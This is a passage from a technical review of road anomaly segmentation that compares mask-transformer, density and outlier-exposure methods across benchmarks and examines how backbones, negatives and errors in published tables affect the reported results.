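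Ackermann and colleagues needed labels to find those masks, because they could not tell from the class probabilities which no-object queries produce masks of coherent objects and which produce noise. They measured each mask's overlap with the labelled anomalies in the ten validation images of RoadAnomaly21 and kept the masks with an average intersection over union above 0.25. They used the same images to find masks that cover ground with ambiguous Cityscapes labels, and added these to the known regions.

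This selection makes a large difference to AP. On the RoadAnomaly21 test set, rejection with the border rule has an AP of 58.4, and the full method has 93.4. On RoadAnomaly, rejection alone reaches 45.3 and the selected masks alone reach 46.0. Combining both with the border rule gives 63.2, and adding the ground masks raises that to 70.9.

Maskomaly never trains on an anomaly, and the paper's subtitle calls it "zero-shot", but much of its performance depends on ten images with labelled anomalies from the same benchmark. By the standard that Blum and colleagues applied to their own density method, Maskomaly should count as using outlier data.

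### Where rejection fails

The most serious problem for mask transformers is that they can assign an anomaly to a known class. Ackermann and colleagues found that more than half of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found lay inside a known-class mask. Nayal and colleagues showed similar failures even after fine-tuning. Their network mistook tractors and boats for cars or trucks, and distant animals for pedestrians. It also labelled a toy car on the road as a car, which is hard to avoid without depth or scale information because a nearby toy car can look like a distant real one.

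Deciding about whole regions makes such mistakes worse. If a model confidently assigns a tractor to a car mask, it can miss the whole tractor, whereas a noisy per-pixel score might still flag part of it. EAM without negatives shows this effect on RoadAnomaly21. Its false positive rate is 20% when the threshold is set to catch 90% of anomalous pixels, but 93.9% when it is set to catch 95% (FPR95), so some anomalies must score as low as ordinary road or sky. With negatives, FPR95 falls to 4.1%, though that version also trained on more street scenes.

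The opposite error also occurs, because a pixel can go unclaimed without showing anything unknown. Maskomaly's gain from its ground masks suggests that plain rejection flags a good deal of ordinary ground. Cityscapes labels such areas inconsistently, so the network doesn't learn to assign them reliably to any class.

Small objects are another weakness. A road mask that covers a distant box gets only a few pixels wrong, so training on large regions does little to teach the network to leave a gap there. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports an AP of 17.2 for Maskomaly on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set and 94.1 on the RoadAnomaly21 validation images, where the objects are larger. The RoadAnomaly21 result favors Maskomaly because the method selected its masks using those same images.

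All five methods also need a segmenter that outputs regions and assigns each one a class, so a car with a per-pixel segmenter would need a different one. Some mask transformers aren't good enough either. Plain rejection did poorly with ResNet-50, and Ackermann and colleagues found masks that overlapped well with anomalies only when using the larger backbones.

### Road and language cues

Researchers have tried to repair these failures with information from outside the masks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* adds a search for gaps in the road to Maskomaly. It proceeds as follows:

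1. Take the mask of the query that draws the road, and fill in its outline to get a solid road area.
2. Mark every part of that area that the road mask itself doesn't cover. These gaps could be cars, people or anomalies.
3. Cut out the image patch around each gap and compare it with 19 descriptions such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". The comparison uses CLIP, which matches images with text.
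4. If one description gets a probability above 0.8, treat the patch as an inlier. Otherwise give the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, this raised AP from 17.2 to 67.4. Adding general descriptions of unusual objects, such as "an unexpected object on the road", raised it to 75.0. On the RoadAnomaly21 validation images, AP fell from 94.1 to 92.8. This pattern makes sense because a small box leaves a hole inside the road area, while a large animal often extends beyond the road's edge and doesn't leave a closed hole.

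The method uses query 20 to find the road and queries 31, 32, 49 and 83 to produce its anomaly masks. These numbers are specific to one trained network. After retraining, other queries could take over these roles, and identifying the new anomaly queries would require labelled anomalies. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, so the gap filter may well recognise many of the test objects.

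Other methods use language to make known regions easier to recognise. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) added cues from MaskCLIP, a variant of CLIP, to the Mask2Anomaly architecture. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, address false alarms on sky and vegetation, which can look unusual although they are known classes. Their method, VL-Anomaly, trains a module that brings the features of pixels and masks close to CLIP's representation of the correct class name. The idea is that an odd-looking cloud should still match the word "sky". The anomaly score is

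1 − max_k (0.7 S_conf + 0.2 S_text + 0.1 S_img),

where S_conf is the segmenter's confidence in class k, S_text is the match between the local features and the class name, and S_img is the match between the whole image and the class name. He and colleagues set the weights by hand using several datasets, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The last term can't locate anything because it has a single value per class for the entire image. Adding it changed AP from 69.7 to 69.5 and FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4%.

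VL-Anomaly raises AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set from Mask2Anomaly's 46.0 to 69.5, according to He and colleagues. But 46.0 is Mask2Anomaly's result on the hidden test set. Rai and colleagues had already reported 69.4 on the validation set, so the gain in AP is only 0.1. The gain in FPR95 may be real. VL-Anomaly's formula doesn't include Mask2Anomaly's filter, which assumes that anomalies never lie in the sky or on the sidewalk. Without that filter, Mask2Anomaly has an FPR95 of 24.1% on the validation set. Language cues would then lower it to 8.4%, slightly better than the 9.5% Mask2Anomaly reaches with the filter, and without making the filter's assumption.

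## How much of the lead remains when the backbone is the same

Methods near the top of the leaderboards often train on negatives, but they also tend to have larger backbones than lower-ranked methods, and some train on more street scenes. The effect of the negatives is easier to see in experiments that run one method with and without them, or different methods on the same features, because little else changes.

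### The standings

The table gives the best method and its AP for each kind of training. Real negatives are objects from photo collections such as COCO and ADE20K, and generated negatives are artificial patches like those NFlowJS uses.

| Test set | Real negatives | Generated negatives | No negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | UNO, 96.3 | UNO, 96.1 | cDNP, 88.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA, 95.1 | UNO, 89.0 | PixOOD, 88.9 |
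| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Maximised entropy on DINOv2, 85.4 | NFlowJS, 89.3 | PixOOD, 85.1 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test | UNO, 74.8 | UNO, 56.4 | cDNP, 62.2 |

Most figures for the first three test sets come from the March 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues and from *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2025). UNO's results with generated patches and the whole Fishyscapes row date from 2024 or earlier, so they are more a record of past results than a current ranking.

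The best score with real negatives is higher than the best score without them by 12.6 points on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 7.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 6.2 on RoadObstacle21. The RoadAnomaly21 gap would shrink to 2.9 if the table included Maskomaly, which reaches 93.4 but used labelled anomalies to choose its masks. On LostAndFound-NoKnown the gap is only 0.3. The score without negatives is PixOOD's 85.1, which led Shoeb and colleagues' ranking, and the 85.4 with real negatives comes from a separate experiment in the same survey.

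In a 2026 paper, Delić and colleagues report that their density method, SAFe, achieves a new best result on RoadObstacle21 without negatives, which would end the lead of outlier exposure there. In another 2026 paper, He and colleagues trained VL-Anomaly with COCO negatives. It has an AP of 95.1 on RoadAnomaly21 and 91.0 on RoadObstacle21, slightly below the older leaders.

VL-Anomaly's two results may not come from the official test server. The paper also reports AUROC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, which Nayal and colleagues don't list among the public benchmark's measures. Its table lists an AP of 91.5 on RoadAnomaly21 for ODIN, an older score that needs no negatives, but the usual figure is 33.1. Either He and colleagues ran ODIN on a much stronger network or they tested on different images.

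The best AP on RoadAnomaly21 in 2021 was 85.5, from maximised entropy with COCO negatives. cDNP and RbA have since exceeded that without negatives, so newer networks have made up for at least one early advantage of outlier exposure.

Scoring by object instead of by pixel changes the ranking. On RoadObstacle21, UEM has an AP of 94.4 but a mean F1 of only 43.3, below PixOOD's 50.8. LR (78.4), UNO (77.7) and EAM (75.6) have the highest mean F1 scores. All three train on negatives and work with whole regions, so cleaner outlines may explain much of their advantage. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD has a higher AP than LR but a much lower mean F1 (44.4 compared with 72.6).

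### The same method with and without negatives

Four methods have published results for both kinds of training. The table shows AP, and the last column is the gain in points.

| Method | Test set | Without real negatives | With real negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | RoadAnomaly21 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 4.8 |
| RbA | RoadObstacle21 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 4.0 |
| EAM | RoadAnomaly21 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 17.5 |
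| EAM | RoadObstacle21 | 66.9 | 92.9 | 26.0 |
| UNO | RoadAnomaly21 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.2 |
| UNO | RoadObstacle21 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| cDNP | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 62.2 | 69.8 | 7.6 |

RbA gives the cleanest comparison because both versions use the same trained network with a Swin-B backbone, a mid-sized transformer, and fine-tuning changes only 0.21% of the network's parameters. Fine-tuning adds four to five points on each track.

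Almost half of the apparent gain from negatives in Shoeb and colleagues' ranking seems to come from comparing two different models. The ranking lists RbA at 95.1 with negatives and 87.9 without, but the 95.1 seems to belong to a later version. Shoeb and colleagues write that RbA uses Swin-L, which has about 200 million parameters, while Nayal and colleagues used the smaller Swin-B for their main results and reported 91.8.

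In Nayal and colleagues' object-level results, the negatives improve different things on the two benchmarks. On RoadObstacle21, the average sIoU of true objects rises from 47.4 to 58.4, so the network covers more of each obstacle. On RoadAnomaly21, sIoU falls slightly, from 56.3 to 55.7, but the average PPV of predicted objects rises from 41.4 to 52.1. There the negatives mostly reduce false alarms on inliers, which is useful but isn't the same as finding more unknown objects. Both measures depend on where the benchmark sets the threshold, so small changes like the 0.6-point drop in sIoU don't mean much.

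EAM's gains are much larger, but they overstate the effect of negatives because the outlier-trained version also trained on more street scenes. The gains also vary widely by benchmark, with AP rising from 9.4 to 63.5 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set but only from 66.7 to 69.4 on the older RoadAnomaly. EAM without negatives is also a weak baseline. On RoadObstacle21, its AP is 21 points lower than that of RbA without negatives.

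UNO's comparison is slightly different, because its version without real negatives still trains on generated patches. Both versions use the same backbone, street scenes and anomaly score. Replacing the patches with ADE20K objects makes almost no difference on RoadAnomaly21 and adds 4.2 points on RoadObstacle21. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it raises AP from 56.4 to 74.8. Real objects therefore seem to help most with small hazards.

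A third version of UNO used pieces of ordinary street scenes as its negatives.

| Negatives for UNO | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of street scenes | 86.5 | 67.2 |
| Generated patches | 82.4 | 74.5 |
| ADE20K objects | 88.5 | 81.8 |

On RoadAnomaly, training with pasted pieces of street comes within two points of training with pasted foreign objects. The network can hardly be learning what unknown objects look like from pieces of street. On the small hazards of Lost and Found, the difference is almost 15 points, so the content of the negatives matters more there.

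cDNP shows that a density method can benefit from negatives as well. Galesso and colleagues trained its segmenter with the maximised entropy procedure and then calculated the score as before. AP rose by 7.6 points and FPR95 fell from 8.9% to 7.5%. Because cDNP adds a logit score to the nearest-neighbour distance, and maximised entropy trains the class probabilities directly, the gain may come mostly from the logits. The result doesn't show that the distances themselves improved.

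### The same training on five backbones

Nayal and colleagues repeated the RbA experiment with five backbones and kept the other settings fixed. The shortfall in the table is 100 minus the starting AP.

| Backbone | RoadAnomaly, without negatives | RoadAnomaly, with negatives | Gain | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | 21.6 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 39% |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 61.9 | 23.8 | 38% |
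| Multiscale ViT | 57.2 | 73.1 | 15.9 | 37% |
| MiT | 65.7 | 78.1 | 12.4 | 36% |
| Swin-B | 78.5 | 85.4 | 6.9 | 32% |

WideResNet-38 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks, and the other three are transformers. Without negatives, switching from ResNet-101 to Swin-B adds 40.4 points, while training ResNet-101 with negatives adds 23.8. Swin-B without negatives also scores slightly higher than every other backbone with them. The gap on a leaderboard between an outlier-trained Swin model and an older convolutional density method is therefore mostly due to the backbone. cDNP's nearest-neighbour distance also improved greatly when the backbone changed from ResNet50 to a vision transformer.

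Training with negatives closes a nearly constant share of the shortfall from 100, between 32% and 39%. The gain in points gets smaller as the backbone gets better, but a network at 78.5 has much less room to improve than one at 21.6, so the smaller gain isn't good evidence that a good enough backbone would make negatives unnecessary. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, the share is lower and varies more, between 18% and 30%, but it doesn't fall steadily with better backbones either. Swin-B goes from 61.0 to 70.8 there and ResNet-101 from 30.1 to 47.1, which is about a quarter of the shortfall in both cases.

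The backbone explains most of the difference in AP between old and new methods, but training with negatives still closes a similar share of the remaining gap to perfect AP. AP isn't a linear measure of skill, so the near-constant share may be partly a coincidence. Even so, the shrinking gains alone are poor evidence that negatives are becoming redundant.

### PEBAL and DenseHybrid on Mask2Former

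Nayal and colleagues also moved two older outlier-trained methods to their Mask2Former with Swin-B. All the outlier-trained versions start from the same trained network, use the same pasting procedure and update the same final layers, although DenseHybrid also has its extra outlier head.

| Method on Mask2Former | Negatives | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation |
|---|---|---|---|
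| Maximum logit | No | 77.3 | 58.5 |
| RbA | No | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 79.0 | 62.7 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.6 | 36.9 |
| RbA | Yes | 85.4 | 70.8 |

With its original network, PEBAL has an AP of 44.4 on RoadAnomaly in Nayal and colleagues' comparison. The new network adds 34.6 points, but plain maximum logit on the same network, without negatives, is only 1.7 points behind. Nearly all of PEBAL's improvement therefore comes from the network, not from its way of using negatives. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Galesso and colleagues list the original PEBAL at 62.4, which would reduce the gain to 16.6 points.

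The transformer backbone seems to contribute more to the improvement than predicting masks does. Without negatives, Mask2Former reaches only 38.1 with ResNet-101 and 21.6 with WideResNet-38, both below PEBAL on its original per-pixel network. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, PEBAL's AP falls from 64.4 to 62.7 with the new network, so we can't assume that a result on large animals also holds for small hazards.

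The comparison may also be unfair to PEBAL. Nayal and colleagues set the two margins in its energy loss to −3.5 for inliers and −2.5 for negatives. Mask2Former's class scores are never negative, so the energy −log Σ_c exp(L_c) can't exceed −log 19, or about −2.94, and no negative can reach its margin. An inlier reaches −3.5 only if one class score is about 2.7, which means about three masks must assign the pixel to the same class. This conflicts with ordinary Mask2Former training, which assigns each class to a single query. These problems could explain part of PEBAL's seven-point loss in inlier accuracy, and other margins might have given better results.

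DenseHybrid does 21.6 points worse on Lost and Found than maximum logit without negatives. Its outlier head takes features from the pixel decoder, which stays frozen during fine-tuning and never learned to represent foreign objects. Fine-tuning a good network with negatives can therefore make it worse if the method doesn't suit the architecture.

### Different methods on DINOv2 features

Several methods use DINOv2, so their results allow a comparison across families with similar pretrained features. The table shows AP.

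| Method on DINOv2 | Negatives | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No | – | 42.7 | 36.9 |
| Maximum logit | No | – | 42.7 | 60.2 |
| PixOOD | No | 68.9 | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | – | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 92.6 | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| Evidential classifier | Yes | 94.2 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| UEM | Yes | 95.6 | 94.4 | 81.0 |

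Shoeb and colleagues' experiment looks like strong evidence that training with negatives helps. Entropy gains 38.8 points on RoadObstacle21, far more than any of RbA's gains on Swin-B, although the DINOv2 network is also strong, with 83% mIoU on Cityscapes.

PixOOD's result explains much of the difference. It reaches 88.9 with DINOv2 features and no negatives, 7.4 points more than the outlier-trained entropy score. The features must therefore already separate most obstacles from the road, but plain entropy is a poor way to use them. Either training on negatives or using a better score corrects this.

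The gain on LostAndFound-NoKnown also depends on the starting score. It is 48.5 points over entropy but only 25.2 over maximum logit. On RoadObstacle21, the survey lists the same AP, 42.73, for both scores, and almost the same FPR95. One of these entries may be a copying error, since the two scores differ by 23 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown. If so, the starting point for the gain of 38.8 could be wrong.

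Even against PixOOD, UEM keeps a lead of 5.5 points on RoadObstacle21. On the same test set, RbA with Swin-B gains 4.0 points from negatives, and UNO with Swin-L gains 4.2 when real objects replace generated patches. Real negatives therefore seem to add roughly four to six points there to a method that is already good. This is much less than the gains of EAM or entropy suggest, but it still removes between a third and a half of the shortfall.

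However, PixOOD's result may overstate how well methods without negatives perform. On road-only test sets, it can use just its road and sidewalk scores, and its version for all 19 classes did almost eight points worse there. Shoeb and colleagues note that LR and two methods that reconstruct the road's appearance, JSRNet and DaCUP, also explicitly rely on knowing which area counts. This is extra information too, although it doesn't describe the obstacles.

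On LostAndFound-NoKnown, no outlier-trained method on DINOv2 is clearly better than PixOOD by AP, and the ordinary classifier is more than 11 points worse. Maximised entropy, UEM and the evidential classifier have a lower FPR95 than PixOOD (1.2% to 1.5%, compared with 4.5%), so outlier training may still help find the hardest objects.

On RoadAnomaly21, UEM leads PixOOD by almost 27 points, but part of PixOOD's weakness on whole images comes from how it combines its class scores. cDNP reaches 88.9 on this set with a smaller vision transformer pretrained only on ImageNet. If a density score on DINOv2 can do at least as well, the advantage of training with negatives is at most about seven points. Nobody in this comparison ran cDNP on DINOv2, so this is a guess.

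### What still differs between the methods

Methods with the same backbone can still differ in other ways, and the amount of street data they train on is probably the most important. UNO trains its segmenter on Mapillary Vistas as well as Cityscapes, so its training covers a much wider range of roads even before negatives are added. Hölle and colleagues point out that EAM and UNO use both Vistas and ADE20K, which covers more kinds of object than COCO. They restricted their training to Cityscapes and COCO to keep comparisons with earlier work fair.

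RoadAnomaly21 shows how large this effect could be. UNO with generated patches scores 96.1 and RbA without negatives scores 86.1, a ten-point gap that is twice what RbA gains from real negatives. The two also differ in backbone size, score and training patches, so the gap can't all be attributed to Vistas. Comparisons with DenseHybrid have a related problem. Nayal and colleagues object that DenseHybrid uses a different model for each benchmark, fine-tuned with several extra datasets, whereas RbA uses one model throughout.

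Backbones can also differ in size and pretraining. Swin-L has the same design as Swin-B but more parameters. Galesso and colleagues used ImageNet weights for their vision transformers because the standard weights were trained on a larger, undisclosed dataset. Methods that use DINOv2 aren't limited to ImageNet, so moving cDNP to DINOv2 would change the training data along with the network.

The training loss also affects the result. Nayal and colleagues tried five losses with the same Mask2Former and pasting procedure. Training on negatives raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 78.5 to between 79.9 and 85.4, depending on the loss. The smallest gain came from a loss that pushes the class probabilities on negatives towards equality, as maximising entropy does. With squared or absolute error, AP rose but FPR95 worsened from 11.8% to about 15.8%. The seven-point gain from negatives on Swin-B therefore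 depends on RbA's own loss.

Over five fine-tuning runs, the AP of RbA on RoadAnomaly varied by only about 0.1, so random variation in fine-tuning can't explain a gain of almost seven points. These runs don't show how much the result would change if the whole segmenter were retrained. UNO's gain of 0.2 on RoadAnomaly21 is small enough to ignore, especially on a test set of 100 images in which a few large animals contribute many of the pixels.

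When training stops may matter more. Galesso and colleagues found that anomaly detection varies greatly from epoch to epoch. It tends to peak before the segmentation loss has converged, then declines as the network becomes overconfident. They still chose their networks by segmentation accuracy, to keep the comparison consistent. A segmenter trained past its detection peak might detect anomalies better after any further training that reduces its confidence. The best control for RbA would be the same 2,000 steps of fine-tuning without pasted objects. The lowest pasting rate Nayal and colleagues tested, 5% of images, already gives an AP of 84.3, close to the 85.5 at 10%.

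### Errors in the published tables

Researchers often copy earlier results into their comparison tables, and several of the copied entries are wrong or refer to different things. Some of the errors are as large as the gains from training on outlier data.

- The comparison published with UNO gives DenseHybrid an AP of 78.7 and an FPR95 of 2.1% on RoadObstacle21. These are its results on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The correct figures are 87.1 and 0.2%, so the error exaggerates UNO's lead by more than eight points.
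- In the same paper, the Fishyscapes row for maximised entropy contains results from the SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets, shifted by one column. Its supposed AP of 15.0 on Lost and Found is really the FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21.
- Hölle and colleagues list UNO at 85.5 on RoadAnomaly, three points below the 88.5 that its developers report.
- Hölle and colleagues also list PixOOD at 96.4 on RoadAnomaly, the best result in their table. This probably counts only the road area, as PixOOD's developers did in their road tests. On whole images, even their improved version averaged only 76.8 over RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Comparing the 96.4 with whole-image results would make density scoring look far better than it is.
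- Nayal and colleagues count SynBoost as outlier-trained, while Shoeb and colleagues don't. SynBoost isn't the best method on any of the test sets, so this doesn't change the leaders, but it would change an average over all methods with or without negatives.

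## Whether the pasted objects and the test objects are of the same kinds

If a detector was trained on pasted cows, a high anomaly score on a cow in a test image is weak evidence that it can detect unknown objects. The network may have learned cows as one more class, labelled "anomaly". Critics of outlier exposure suspect that this happens often enough to explain much of its lead. The overlap can be a coincidence, because COCO and the test sets can contain the same kinds of objects. Hiding the test labels doesn't prevent it, because the test images are public and researchers can see that they include elephants, for example, when choosing their negatives.

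Supporters of outlier exposure accept part of this. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), who introduced UNO in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, write that real negatives bias a detector towards outliers that look like them, but they expect it to find other outliers too if the negatives are more varied than the inliers. Shoeb and colleagues define training outliers as samples that "resemble potential OoD objects", so some overlap is part of the design. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection* (2018), which deals with whole-image classifiers, offers ImageNet as an approximation of an ideal set of negatives. The ideal set would contain "the entire diversity of the visual world", and therefore every test object.

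This overlap is a problem for anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of how the car will handle an object that no dataset contains. It isn't a problem for a car maker, since training on cows is sensible if cows wander onto the road.

### How many kinds match

The usual filter removes only images that show inlier classes. Nine of COCO's 80 object categories are Cityscapes classes or belong to one: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train, truck, traffic light and stop sign. All ten animal categories remain (bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe). ADE20K's standard list of 150 classes has a single class for animals and separate classes for aeroplane, boat, box, tent and toy.

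An exact count of the shared types isn't possible for most test sets. Chan and colleagues give the number of types in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 but name only some of them. The table compares COCO's categories with the types that researchers have named.

| Test set | Types | Named | Also in COCO | Not in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 26 | 12 | Elephant, cow, horse, aeroplane | Tractor, boat trailer, tent, piano, jet ski, rickshaw, carriage, traffic cone |
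| RoadObstacle21 | 31 | 3 | Stuffed toy (as teddy bear) | Sleigh, tree stump |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 7 | 2 | None | Box, pallet |
| Fishyscapes Static | 12 | 12 | All 12 | None |

If each named object is a separate type, between 4 and 18 of the 26 types in RoadAnomaly21 (15% to 69%) have a COCO category. For RoadObstacle21 the range is 1 to 29 of 31, which is too wide to be useful. Only Fishyscapes Static allows a full count, and all of its types have a COCO category.

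The overlap in RoadAnomaly21 looks larger when counted by image instead of by type. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 of its 100 images and appear alongside vehicles in another seven, so about two-thirds of the images contain an animal. Many of these animals probably belong to a COCO category or look like one that does. But AP is calculated over pixels, and Chan and colleagues don't report how many of the anomalous pixels belong to animals.

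Matching by name is also crude. COCO has no category for deer, but it has cows and horses, which look a lot like deer. It has no category for boat trailers either, but it has one for the boats on them.

### Scores for animals, vehicles and everything else

If familiarity matters, training on COCO should help most with animals. Chan and colleagues scored the three groups of anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 separately, leaving out the seven mixed images. Two of their methods, maximum softmax (without negatives) and maximised entropy (with COCO negatives), make a fairly clean comparison because both use DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet-38 backbone.

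| Anomalies | Images | AP, maximum softmax | AP, maximised entropy | FPR95, maximum softmax | FPR95, maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59 | 25.2 | 92.2 | 75.6% | 7.2% |
| Vehicles | 23 | 30.2 | 79.0 | 71.9% | 17.8% |
| Other | 11 | 26.1 | 51.6 | 57.7% | 18.3% |

AP rises by 67 points for animals, 49 for vehicles and about 26 for the rest. AP also depends on the share of anomalous pixels, which may differ between the groups, but the groups come in the same order on FPR95, which falls to about a tenth of its original value for animals, a quarter for vehicles and a third for the rest. This is the most direct evidence for the familiarity explanation.

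Other explanations are possible. Rickshaws and carriages resemble inlier vehicles, so they would be hard to detect whatever the negatives were. Animals may also be easier in general. Embedding Density, which trains on no negatives, has an AP of 43.9 for animals, 30.3 for vehicles and 24.2 for the rest. But animals aren't easier for every method, since image resynthesis does slightly better on vehicles (57.8) than on animals (51.4). The rest comprises only 11 images, so a few objects could change its result a lot.

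Even in that group, which includes traffic cones and tents that are not COCO categories, AP nearly doubles and FPR95 falls by two-thirds. The same two methods differ just as much on road obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax has an AP of 15.7 and an FPR95 of 16.6%, while maximised entropy has an AP of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8%. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP more than doubles. The test obstacles include sleighs, tree stumps and pallets, which are not COCO categories either, so a network can apparently gain a lot from negatives that are not the kinds of object in the test.

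These results also can't come from detecting pasted edges, because the test objects were physically on the road and the maximised entropy method uses whole photographs for training. However, scoring on both sets covers only the road area, where a network only has to tell an object from the road surface, which is easier than telling an unknown object from everything else in a street.

The standings give mixed evidence for the familiarity explanation. Methods trained with real negatives have a clear lead on RoadAnomaly21, which contains many animals, and almost no lead on LostAndFound-NoKnown. This difference fits the explanation. But their lead is largest on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which comes from the same recordings as LostAndFound-NoKnown.

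The choice of dataset may explain part of this. UNO, which leads on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, was trained on ADE20K, while the leading outlier-trained result on LostAndFound-NoKnown used COCO. Of the two datasets, only ADE20K has a class for boxes. UNO and EAM, two mask transformers trained on ADE20K, also have a much higher AP on the Fishyscapes test set than Mask2Anomaly, which was trained on COCO. These methods also differ in backbone and street data, so this is only a guess.

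### What UNO's two scores detect

If familiarity matters, UNO's negative-class score should do better on objects that resemble the negatives, and its inlier uncertainty should do better on objects that don't.

The network multiplies a feature vector by one weight vector per class to get the logits, which it converts to probabilities. Delić and colleagues found that these weight vectors are almost at right angles to each other in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. An outlier that resembles the negatives has a long feature vector that points along the negative class's weight vector. If this gives a logit of 6 for the negative class and 0 for each of the ten inlier classes, the negative class gets a probability of 0.98. An outlier unlike the negatives might have a short feature vector, with all 11 logits close to 0 and all 11 probabilities close to 0.09. Its negative-class score is low, but its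 highest inlier probability is far below the 0.98 of a typical inlier, so the uncertainty score can still detect it.

Delić and colleagues report both scores for three road validation sets, after fine-tuning on ADE20K objects.

| Test set | AP, uncertainty | AP, negative class | AP, both | FPR95, uncertainty | FPR95, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 66.2 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 8.0% | 19.8% |
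| Fishyscapes Static | 72.1 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 74.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The negative-class score has a higher AP than uncertainty on RoadAnomaly, which contains many animals, and on Static, where all the objects are of familiar kinds. Uncertainty has the higher AP on Lost and Found. This is the expected pattern if the negative-class score works better on familiar kinds of objects, although the box class in ADE20K makes the contrast less clear.

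FPR95 and AP rank the two scores in opposite orders on both datasets. On RoadAnomaly, the negative-class score has a better AP than uncertainty but a much higher FPR95. One possible reason is that it detects the animals very well but misses some of the rocks, tyres and construction equipment. On Lost and Found, it has a worse AP but a lower FPR95.

The two scores also seem to respond to different anomalies. Across anomalous pixels, their correlation is 0.13 on RoadAnomaly, 0.01 on Static and 0.27 on Lost and Found. If every anomaly were either a familiar or an unfamiliar object, the correlation should be clearly negative, so this division cannot fully explain how the scores differ.

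### The sea-and-chair test

Delić and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, choosing the kinds of object for both training and testing. They trained a model with sea as its only kind of negative, then tested it on pasted pieces of sea and on pasted chairs. The closed-set model in the table was trained without negatives.

| Score | AP, pasted sea | AP, pasted chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set model | 16.2 | 11.9 |
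| UNO, uncertainty only | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| UNO, negative class only | 95.4 | 76.2 |
| UNO, both | 96.7 | 82.3 |

The full score clearly benefits when the test objects are of a kind used as negatives. Its AP reaches 96.7 on sea, compared with 82.3 on chairs, which were never negatives. But AP on chairs is still 70 points higher than with the closed-set model, compared with 80 points higher on sea, so most of the improvement carries over to a kind of object not used as a negative.

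The uncertainty score gains almost as much on chairs (39 points) as on sea (43 points). The negative-class score depends more on familiarity: its AP is 19 points lower on chairs than on sea. Adding uncertainty to it raises AP by 1.3 points on sea and 6.1 on chairs, which supports the idea that uncertainty helps most with unfamiliar objects.

The most surprising number is the 76.2. If the network had learned only to recognise sea as the negative class, that class would not respond to chairs. The network is also unlikely to have learned a general idea of what an object looks like, because sea is a texture without a shape. It may have learned to put anything unlike a street in the negative class, or it may have learned to detect pasting. The chairs were pasted as well, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

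The evidence also covers only one pair of object kinds. Training on chairs and testing on sea would show whether the transfer works in both directions. A test on real chairs standing on a road would rule out pasting as the explanation.

### Evidence from whole-image classifiers

Whole-image classifiers avoid the problem of pasting, because each photograph is either an inlier or an outlier. In one experiment, Delić and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as inliers and part of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, as negatives. The negative-class score did better than uncertainty on test sets similar to the negatives, but worse on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like the inliers.

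"Close" here means close in the network's features, not similar to a person. The outliers whose features lay along the negative direction included house numbers and photographs of places, though neither is an obvious match for a collection of object photographs. Two kinds with different names can therefore be close for the network, so counting matching categories could understate how much the negatives cover.

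The same paper also compares training with and without real negatives on two sets of inliers, CIFAR-10 and 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200). For ImageNet-200, the negatives are the other 800 ImageNet classes. Near outliers are similar in meaning to the inliers. Far outliers include textures for both sets, digits for CIFAR-10, and photographs of plant and animal species for ImageNet-200. The table shows AUROC averaged over three runs.

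| Inliers and outliers | Maximum softmax, no negatives | Outlier exposure | UNO, generated negatives | UNO, real negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 89.6 |

With CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improves detection of far outliers almost as much as near ones, even though the far sets include handwritten digits. With ImageNet-200, it slightly improves detection of near outliers but slightly worsens detection of far ones. Similarly, UNO gains 3.9 points on near outliers and loses 2.9 on far ones when real negatives replace generated ones.

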